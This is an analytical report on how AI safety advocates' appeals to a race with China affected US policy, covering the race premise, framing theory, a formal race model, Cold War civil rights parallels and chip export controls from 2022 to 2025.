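# Arguing for AI safety by appeal to a race with China: what it won and what it cost

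## What competition framing is and how it entered AI policy

Competition framing means arguing for a measure by saying it will help one's country beat a rival, whatever other reasons its supporters have. In American debates about artificial intelligence, the rival is nearly always China. Technology companies and defence officials have argued this way for years. Since about 2021, people who mainly worry that advanced AI could do severe harm, whichever country builds it, have also used this argument to win support for safety measures. It is unclear whether that helped them.

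There are two arguments for requiring AI companies to guard the weights of their most capable models. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. The first argument is about harm. A thief could strip out the developer's safeguards and use the copy to attack computer networks, and the developer could neither repair the copy nor switch it off. On this view, it hardly matters whether the thief is a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The second argument is about competition with China, which could gain by theft what American companies spent fortunes to build. Both arguments draw on the same facts. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) judge that security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out state-backed hackers.

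The two arguments diverge when a company wants to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. If the worry is misuse, publishing a dangerous model defeats the purpose of the rule, whatever the company's nationality, but if the worry is China's position, the answer depends on whether open release helps the United States. People who share the goal of helping the United States can disagree about the means, as they did in July 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) recounts that executives of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were closing the gap through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Amid talk of banning open models, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, published an open letter against restrictions, arguing that American leadership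 in technology depends on an open ecosystem.

The second argument rests on the race premise, the belief that two countries are racing to advanced AI and that the winner gains a lasting advantage. A person can believe the race is real and still doubt that the advantage would last. President Trump stated the premise without qualification, in a line quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026): "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war" between the two countries, He and Heeks trace that story largely to the securitization of AI.

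In this report, safety advocates are people and groups whose main stated concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including some who work inside AI companies and government. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking machines or related services abroad. Enmity, a term from a formal model of AI races, is how much worse a competitor considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A competitor with no enmity would be content for a rival to win, provided the rival's AI was safe.

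### How the race premise reached Washington

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. An American reader looking for a rival could point to its language. In the English text, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition", seeks a "first-mover advantage", and aims to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It describes other developed countries as already treating AI as a national strategy, so it was presenting its plan at least partly as a response. It also calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development and for laws and safety assessments by 2025. The 2030 targets concern research standing,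 regulation and an AI industry worth over a trillion yuan, and don't include any single invention that would decide the competition for whoever had it first.

Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, so the state did not start the AI boom.

American technology and defence circles noticed the plan at once. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a sponsored piece in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. It also retells a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars of public money, claiming that his company had to keep pace with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI,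 artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

In his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg put the rivalry to a different use, as an argument for limiting regulation of American tech companies. Facebook's chief executive had been called to answer for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked what sort of regulation would not help, Zuckerberg said companies should get special consent for features like face recognition, but that American firms must still be free to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*. Later, Senator Dan Sullivan asked whether Facebook could have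 started in a Chinese dormitory. The transcript in *Senator Sullivan 5 Questions to Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, from Sullivan's office, shows Zuckerberg calling Chinese internet companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" just before Sullivan turned to regulating or breaking up large companies. Zuckerberg had prepared for that subject in his notes, which a photographer captured and Barr quotes in *Facebook’s China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg’s Hearing Notes*: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

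Transformer combines the two answers into a single warning against restricting facial recognition. This makes the testimony sound more hostile to rules than it was, since Zuckerberg also endorsed a consent requirement. The notes are better evidence, because they show that the company had prepared the China argument for use against antitrust, which had little to do with AI.

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up, gave the premise official standing. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote in their 2021 report. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The export controls were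 the only one of these measures that would slow anyone down, and their effect would be on China. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council told The Wire China for *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that Schmidt had "wielded a ton of influence" on technology policy towards China, through the commission and through personal relationships with officials and their staff.

In an essay for the journal Daedalus, Schmidt (2022) was fairly modest about what winning would bring. He wrote of "tremendous economic and strategic advantages" for those who capitalise on AI, and of immense stakes for long-term national competitiveness. Such advantages need not be permanent. Transformer dates the stronger version of the case mostly to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when it became popular in Washington to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first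 would seize lasting dominance. Talk of a race therefore predates this stronger version, which was the one many safety advocates found persuasive, because they already expected AI to become that powerful.

### Who used the premise, and what they wanted

Technology companies at first wanted to avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds that industry-minded opponents invoked an arms race with China to argue against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. Later the companies also wanted investment, subsidies and faster construction of data centres. Defence companies wanted contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8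 billion in 2024, and in 2022 Scale won a defence contract worth $249 million. Transformer presents these facts together, and they suggest a link, but a Pentagon that already feared China would have been buying AI anyway.

Security officials wanted a military lead, and at first they sought Silicon Valley's cooperation to get it. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, appealed for that cooperation by pointing to China's ambitions. Under President Biden the aim widened to holding China back. In autumn 2022, when the first sweeping chip controls were introduced, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly tied advanced computing to national security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a hostile account, treats that link as the precondition for measures that advocates of "compute governance", the idea of steering AI through the chips it needs, were pushing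 for.

Safety advocates reasoned, roughly, that chips are countable and come from few factories, so a government that controls them has some say over who builds dangerous systems and how fast. Many also feared powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian state. Neither reason requires wanting American companies to go faster, which distinguishes safety advocates from the other two groups, at least in principle. In Washington, the groups overlapped. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Schmidt's commission. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, names him among several people behind the 2022 controls who had crossed paths at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and in the White House science office. There may be no clear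 answer to whether such a person argued from safety or from security.

The most direct attempt to trace this history is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper dated April 28, 2026, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. One of the four wrote the Transformer article and based much of it on this paper. The researchers use documents to trace how the technology industry has publicly invoked a race with China and which policies this served. The article compares testimony, essays, advertisements and submissions to government with the contracts, appointments and donations of the people who made them. The researchers find that the industry used this one story to support a sweeping agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, for example, mention China more than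 thirty times and invoke it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

The article also challenges the story's accuracy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the latest Five-Year Plan includes exploring paths to it. On balance, the published record suggests that China is more interested in using AI in its factories and hospitals than in racing to build AGI, though published plans would not reveal a secret programme.

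Evidence of this kind is good for establishing who said what and who stood to gain, but much weaker for establishing whether anyone changed their mind. The intelligence official who listened to Altman's claim and took it for a sales pitch is a reminder that officials can hear the race argument many times without believing it, or can believe it for reasons of their own.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which is also part of the story the article tells. The foundation funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses its funding and names the foundation's grantees. Still, Hashim edits Transformer. In the headline,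 Silicon Valley does the selling, but part of the article's evidence concerns people supported by a safety-minded foundation.

It matters whether the race premise is true, because strengthening a true belief does little harm. Arbel and Tokson think it is false. They argue that AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so fast that when the leader speeds up, the follower does too. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. The one serious exception they allow is an AI that can improve itself, which might turn a small lead into a large one, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect of a decisive lead more seriously but still oppose racing, because the United States might lose, the contest might start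 a war, and humans might lose control of whatever the winner built. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Which cases count, and what to ask of them

A measure counts as a case if some of its backers supported it for safety reasons and the public argument for it relied on rivalry. Zuckerberg's testimony fails the first condition, so it is only background. A testing requirement whose supporters spoke only of accidents would fail the second. The same conditions apply to the older comparisons, clean energy and biosecurity, except that the danger is climate change or disease instead of AI. The first condition is harder to apply because it depends on motives, and people who choose an argument for its effect seldom record that they did.

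Three questions then apply to every case. The first, entrenchment, is whether the race premise became harder to question because safety advocates also used it. *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Computer Weekly's summary of a set of Cambridge essays, reports a worry that the race story can make itself true and that its power has little to do with its accuracy. The second, narrowing, is whether measures that do not help win the race lose their standing as serious policy. Cooperation with China on safety standards and a slower pace at the frontier are obvious candidates.

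The third question is whether the argument won a durable gain, meaning a measure that survives a change of government or a change in how officials define winning. Many Biden officials thought winning meant reaching AGI before China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". An official who switches from the first definition to the second can still believe in the race and conclude that the United States should be selling chips abroad.

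The main difficulty in judging the effect of the China argument is that nobody can observe what would have happened had safety advocates argued differently. Companies and defence officials were already spreading the race premise before 2021, and outside events reinforced it. Within days of DeepSeek releasing a strong model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating talk of AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. He did not need safety advocates to suggest the idea. So if belief in the race grew after a safety campaign, that alone is little evidence that the campaign caused it. The order of events is some help, as is a comparison with similar measures whose backers did not mention China. Stronger evidence would be an official who adopted a reason that safety advocates had been pressing, such as the claim that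 whoever builds AGI first will gain lasting dominance, and then used it to reject a safety measure.

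## How an argument from rivalry can help or hurt its users later

Suppose a safety group wants Congress to fund a government laboratory that tests frontier AI. The group tells a sceptical senator that American AI will outsell China's only if customers trust it. The senator votes for the money, and the group gets its laboratory. But the senator now has one more reason to think that AI policy is about beating China, and will probably still think so when later bills come up, including some that matter more to the group than the laboratory did.

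Competition framing can help or hurt advocates mainly because what they ask for differs from what listeners must believe to agree.

### What it can cost

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), is the standard account of how audiences come to believe that something threatens their survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the threat can be environmental, economic, societal or political as well as military. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call declaring such a threat a speech act, because it is an action, like making a promise or a bet, as well as a description. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* points out that the declaration can fail, because the speaker has to convince an audience to lift the issue above ordinary politics.

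An audience can accept the threat without accepting any particular remedy. A senator who believes that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the nation has grounds to fund a testing laboratory, but equally good grounds to support subsidies, secrecy and faster permits for data centres, and safety advocates can't control which of these the senator pursues.

Companies and defence officials were already promoting the race premise, so the extent of this harm depends on how much the support of safety advocates added. It may have added more than one would expect from their numbers. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how movements win people over. One of its examples is the American campaign for nuclear disarmament, which recruited former members of the defence establishment to speak at its rallies. Listeners give extra weight to speakers who seem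 to be arguing against the position expected of them. Someone who has spent years warning that AI could be catastrophic, and who then says that America must build it first, gives the race premise the same kind of credibility. This is a plausible guess about officials in Washington, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

In sociology, a frame is an interpretation of events that includes what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do. In 1986 David Snow and three colleagues described four ways in which movements fit their frames to an audience. Bridging joins two compatible but unconnected causes. Amplification plays up a belief the audience already holds. Extension presents the movement's aims as also covering the audience's concerns, and transformation replaces old understandings with new ones. Competition framing is mostly amplification and extension, because advocates play up the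 belief in a race and then present safety as a way to win it.

Extension has sometimes hurt the movements that used it. Benford and Snow cite studies in which it set off quarrels inside movements over ideological purity and turf, and a study of the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886 in which ordinary supporters extended the movement's message further than its leaders would accept. An AI equivalent would be a defence hawk who joins a coalition to protect model weights from theft, then wants it to back a crash programme to build AGI.

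People who oppose safety rules can use the same premise. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That year, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws said that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

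Abiri breaks the position into three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that racing without safeguards improves security on balance. He disputes the first with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads vanish that quickly, it makes little sense to give up lasting safeguards for one. But a safety advocate who has spent the previous year telling Congress that some measure would preserve America's lead can't easily use this reply, having already conceded the first assumption. The advocate must dispute the other two instead, and the companies usually have the best figures on what it costs to comply with a rule. It is less clear that the concession changes votes, since Zuckerberg used China against regulation in 2018 without any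 help from safety advocates, and the companies Abiri quotes would surely have done the same.

Narrowing is slower and harder to see. Benford and Snow note that once a movement has named a problem and its causes, it tends to limit which solutions count as "reasonable". If the problem is that China might get ahead, a slower pace at the frontier looks like a way of causing the problem rather than a cautious option with drawbacks. Joint standards with China are a little easier to defend, since a person can want to beat a rival and still want rules for the contest, but they too start to need special justification.

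Two Cambridge researchers anticipated much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and concluded that both deserved attention. The dangers they listed included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper prize at a leading AI ethics conference, so its warning was not obscure. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on it to argue that race rhetoric encourages people to regard ethical considerations as "impediments" and to drop them from research and development. *Killer Apps* (2019), from CNAS, a Washington think tank with close ties to the defence sector, also argued that the arms-race story misread the dangers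 of AI and created significant new ones.

These were predictions, made before most safety advocates had taken up the argument. The American preference for markets could also explain any narrowing that followed. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how official texts from 2023 to 2025 use words such as "safety". European Union officials write about AI as a product to certify, while US officials write about it as a system to optimise, which fits that preference. A proposal to slow down would have struggled in that setting even if China had no AI industry.

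The remaining cost arises when the rivalry changes. The harm from a stolen model is the same whoever is president, so an argument from harm holds up for as long as the danger does. An argument from rivalry also depends on officials still seeing a rival and defining winning in a way that makes the measure useful. A truce could lead them to stop seeing China as a rival. David Sacks changed what counted as winning when he said America wins if the world runs on its technology, though neither the technology nor China's behaviour had changed. After such a change, advocates have to start again with officials who never heard the argument from harm, or heard it only as a supporting point.

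### What it can gain

The argument may still work. Bridging can bring in people who would never have joined for safety alone, and who hold budgets, committee seats and security clearances. Benford and Snow describe West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund who linked their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups, and mobilised people far beyond their own ranks. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, makes the strongest case for race rhetoric's usefulness in Washington, although she considers it dangerous. She describes competition with China as close to the only way left to rally both parties behind spending government resources. If she is right, advocates who refused to use the rhetoric in those years would often have given up a compromised gain without having a better one available.

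A gain can also outlast the argument that won it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes two ways a policy reshapes the politics around it. First, it creates resources and incentives. An agency's staff want to keep their jobs, and firms that have paid to comply with a rule may not want newcomers to escape it. Second, it gives people information and cues about how to interpret the world. The literature Pierson draws on is mostly about welfare states, but the reasoning applies easily to AI safety. Once a testing laboratory has employees, equipment and companies that rely on its results, a new government needs a reason to close it, so inertia partly replaces the China argument as its support.

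Pierson's second route is less comforting. A government that bans chip sales to one country tells its own officials, every time they process a licence, that this country is an adversary in AI. The same measure can therefore give safety advocates a durable institution and entrench the race premise. The institution may also survive but lose its purpose, since staff may keep their jobs by taking on whatever task a new government prefers. *When Effect Becomes Cause* offers no formula for predicting which will happen, and Pierson complained that research on policy feedback was still mostly anecdotal.

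The other possible gain does not depend on changing anyone's mind. In *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson describe rhetorical coercion, in which a claimant bases a demand on principles the opponent has publicly endorsed, leaving the opponent no acceptable way to refuse. Their case is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Israeli leaders had long tied full citizenship to military service, so they found it hard to answer Druze veterans who asked for equal treatment.

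A politician who has said for years that America must beat China can't comfortably vote against measures to stop Chinese spies from stealing American model weights, because there is little to say in public for leaving the weights exposed. The same pressure works much less well for a rule that every new model must pass a government test before release. The politician can agree that America must win but deny that the test helps, and many listeners will think that a respectable answer. The argument can also constrain the safety advocates who use it. If they have argued in public that the lead over China comes first, they will find it hard to respond when a company says that their next proposal would shorten it.

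### The race as a calculation

Some advocates think a larger American lead is a safety measure, because a developer that is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Chip export controls are one way to get such a lead. The best-known formal treatment of the idea is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that models how much safety each team in an AI race would choose. Its simplest useful case has two teams that each know how capable the other is.

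Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for both teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a team considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

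Call the gap in capability *D*, and let *s* now stand for the leader's safety level. The trailing team has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can cut its own precautions until it overtakes the leader. To make up the gap it has to go just below *s* − *D*, and since its safety level is also its chance of success, it can expect just under *s* − *D*.

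Cutting precautions therefore pays when *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. Subtract *s* from both sides and rearrange, and the condition becomes *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that keeps its safety level at or below *D*/*e* gives the other team no reason to overtake. If it goes any higher, the other team cuts corners, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. The leader thus settles at *D*/*e*, or at 1 when the lead is as large as the enmity or larger. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. (Strictly, *D*/*e* is a ceiling. Two teams that both started out reckless could get stuck below it. But if both start out fully careful and trim their precautions little by little in response to each other, they stop at *D*/*e*.)

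If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.8, which means a one in five chance of disaster. The trailing team's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 if it stays behind and just under 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If a hostile campaign then wins measures that raise the lead to 0.3, but its hostility doubles enmity to 0.5, safety falls to 0.6. The chance of disaster doubles to two in five, even though the leader is further ahead.

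| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

The second row shows the outcome advocates of a larger lead hope for, in which enmity stays the same and the extra lead removes the danger completely. In this example, the campaign improves safety if it keeps enmity below 0.375 and reduces safety if enmity rises above that. More generally, safety falls whenever enmity grows by a larger proportion than the lead, unless the leader is already so far ahead that it can be totally safe. The third row, where enmity rises but the lead doesn't, is the worst of the four. A campaign would produce roughly this result if it spread the race premise and then lost the vote.

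Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the trailing team's, so the leader's enmity makes no difference to the answer. If America leads, a speech in Washington changes the result only through its effect on Beijing, or by changing the lead. Werner makes the same point informally, noting that the companies address American officials but China's leaders are listening too. If they come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will live permanently under someone else's rule, she argues, they have every reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop the leader from getting there. Measures that slow China down might raise its enmity more than any speech could, which makes it hard to separate the harm done by the argument from the harm done by the policy.

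Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a 75 percent chance of disaster when no team knows these capabilities and 83 percent when every team knows them all. Campaigns that publicize how close the rival has come could therefore do harm even when they are accurate.

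None of these figures is an estimate, because nobody knows how to measure enmity between two countries on a scale from 0 to 1, or how many units of lead a chip ban adds. The calculation also assumes that the first powerful AI will be transformative, which is most of the race premise, so it can't help anyone decide whether that premise is true. It shows only that someone who fully accepts the premise still has reason to worry about hostility.

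A more serious omission here is politics. In the calculation, a leader automatically spends its whole lead on safety. A real company or government that believes it is racing might spend the lead on getting further ahead, which is what critics of competition framing expect. The calculation also has no government that could require precautions from the leader, no elections and no lobbying. Each team chooses once, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) lets developers choose between safe and unsafe work repeatedly, with the risk of disaster growing as they skip precautions. The calculation also gives everyone who can suffer a say, but *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points to people in neutral countries who bear the risk of a race without taking part in it.

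A little evidence on how people behave in such a race comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved one and a half steps and paid more right away but raised the chance of a setback for any player who won or tied. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that cautious people would play more cautiously. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were as common when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent.

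The other player did seem to matter. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead. The second finding fits the hope that a lead encourages caution, but it is weak. It only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and did not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers also looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed. The experiment did not vary how players felt about each other, so the effect of enmity, on which the whole calculation depends, remains untested.

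### Civil rights in the Cold War

Arguments from rivalry have a longer record in the American civil rights movement. In the late 1940s and 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for the goodwill of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa, campaigners and officials argued that racial segregation was helping the Soviets. The legal historian Mary Dudziak describes this history in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000).

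Her central document is the brief that President Truman's Justice Department filed in December 1952 in Brown v. Board of Education, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools. The government, which was not a party to the case, told the justices that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills", and quoted a letter from the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, on the damage to American diplomacy. In May 1954 the Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Within an hour the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, was sending the news to Eastern Europe.

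The ruling survived every later change of government and the collapse of the Soviet Union, partly because the Court never mentioned the Cold War in its opinion. It relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so nobody could say that the ruling had lost its basis when the rivalry ended. Measures seem to last longer when the law that creates them includes a reason that doesn't depend on the rivalry. It is unclear how much the brief contributed. Lawyers for the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, had been winning cases against segregated universities on constitutional grounds since the 1930s, and they might well have won this one without Acheson.

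The ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education* also changed the law more than it changed schools. The government wanted a better reputation abroad, and the famous judgment gave it much of that at once. The government's brief had suggested that schools might desegregate gradually, and many southern districts barely did. Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that just over 1% of black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children in the 1963–64 school year.

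In *Eyes Off the Prize* (2003), Carol Anderson argues that the NAACP retreated from human rights to a narrower programme of legal and political equality as anti-communists came to portray economic rights as a Soviet idea. After the Second World War, the NAACP had spoken of human rights, by which it meant jobs, housing, health care and education as well as the vote. In 1947 it took its case to the United Nations with a petition edited by W. E. B. Du Bois. The Soviet Union took up the petition with enthusiasm, which embarrassed Washington. The NAACP dismissed Du Bois in 1948. When another group accused the United States of genocide before the United Nations in 1951, NAACP leaders helped the government rebut the charge.

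This looks very like narrowing, and the movement's own leaders took part in it. But the Cold War argument probably didn't cause it. The government was punishing dissent directly in these years. In 1950, for example, the State Department took away the passport of Paul Robeson, the singer and activist, who had criticised American racism while abroad. A study by Valocchi that Benford and Snow cite finds that the movement settled on a language of rights mostly because of who controlled the funding and which organisations political elites favoured or repressed. On this evidence, the claims about jobs and housing would have been in trouble whatever the NAACP had said about the Soviet Union. Its choice of argument may have made it easier to justify retreating from them.

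Segregationists used the rivalry too. Politicians across the South called desegregation a communist plot, and the NAACP could hardly reply that communism was no threat when its own allies in Washington were saying the opposite. The argument also lost force after it succeeded. According to Dudziak, the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 persuaded many foreign observers that the American government was on the right side, and the Vietnam War soon replaced segregation as the main harm to the country's reputation. When Martin Luther King turned to poverty in the last years of his life, he had no comparable foreign policy argument.

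In one respect, the comparison with desegregation during the Cold War makes competition framing in AI look better than it is. Segregation gave the United States no advantage over the Soviet Union, so abolishing it was compatible with winning the contest. Protecting model weights from theft is similarly compatible with winning, but an official who wants to win can see a long safety test before each release as a harmful delay.

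## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Chip export controls slow China down and require nothing of American AI developers, so an official who wants the United States to win the race has little reason to see them as slowing American AI down. They cost American chip companies sales, and most of the resistance has come from those companies. Few other measures that safety advocates support have got as far by appealing to rivalry with China.

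### What the 2022 rules restricted

The Commerce Department published the rules on October 7, 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes four linked restrictions. China could no longer buy the best AI chips, the American software for designing them, the American machines for making them, or the American components it would need to build such machines itself. The last three restrictions supported the first by making it harder for China to produce its own chips. In September, when only the ban on chip sales was public, critics had complained that it would send Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese chip designers and so help those designers catch up.

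According to CSIS, the ban covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, so the second threshold restricted data-centre chips but not those in game consoles. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal. The rules also applied to foreign companies, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment, and Washington required anyone using it to follow the rules.

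Earlier controls had tried to keep chips from China's military while allowing sales to its businesses. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building some of the world's leading supercomputers with the banned chips, which it could still get through shell companies. In 2022 the Biden administration abandoned the distinction and stopped sales of advanced chips to everyone in China.

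### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave the official reasons for the controls, saying that China used advanced chips to produce advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan had given a broader reason in a speech three weeks earlier. In a passage that ChinaTalk reproduces, he said that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips because so many other technologies depend on them. At a Brookings event (2022) a week before the rules came out, Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Sullivan's staff, described the speech as setting out an approach to "technology competition".

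The press release does not mention accidents, or developers losing control of their systems. Safety advocates had those dangers in mind too, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the fullest version of their case, although it came out more than a year after the controls. It argues that computing power is easier to govern than the other things AI needs. A large data centre is hard to hide. A government can deny someone chips, but it can't easily deny them an idea already on the internet. Counting a developer's chips also gives a rough estimate of how large a model it could train.

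These points would apply to a reckless developer in any country. The argument for aiming controls at China in particular depends on the hope, discussed in the previous section, that a larger American lead would leave time for caution.

The evidence that such thinking shaped the 2022 rules is indirect and comes mostly from careers and grants. Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan all went from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, to the Biden White House. Khan had written for CSET about which chips and chipmaking tools China could not replace. The Cairo Review argues that former CSET officials drove the controls and strongly influenced Sullivan, and that a concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI became a concern about China. It may be right about their influence, but its account of their motive is weaker, since CSET studies security and its former staff could have favoured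 chip controls without worrying about runaway AI. People with ties to safety-minded funders probably helped the administration work out how to impose controls that it already had its own reasons to want.

### Tighter rules, then sales

Nvidia got round the two-part test by slowing the connections between chips. The A800 and H800, which it made for China, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit, but otherwise kept most of the banned chips' capabilities. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about two thousand H800s. In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the connection test and relied on measures of processing power, which brought both chips under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training models but good for running them. In December 2024 the administration added more chipmaking tools to the control lists and many more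 Chinese companies to its trade blacklist.

A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his officials issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could still buy chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and everyone else faced limits on quantity. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models and set security standards for the data centres that would hold them. It was the closest export policy came to the general idea of governing AI through chips, because it also limited sales to countries that weren't rivals.

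The Trump administration withdrew the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the framework held back innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier.

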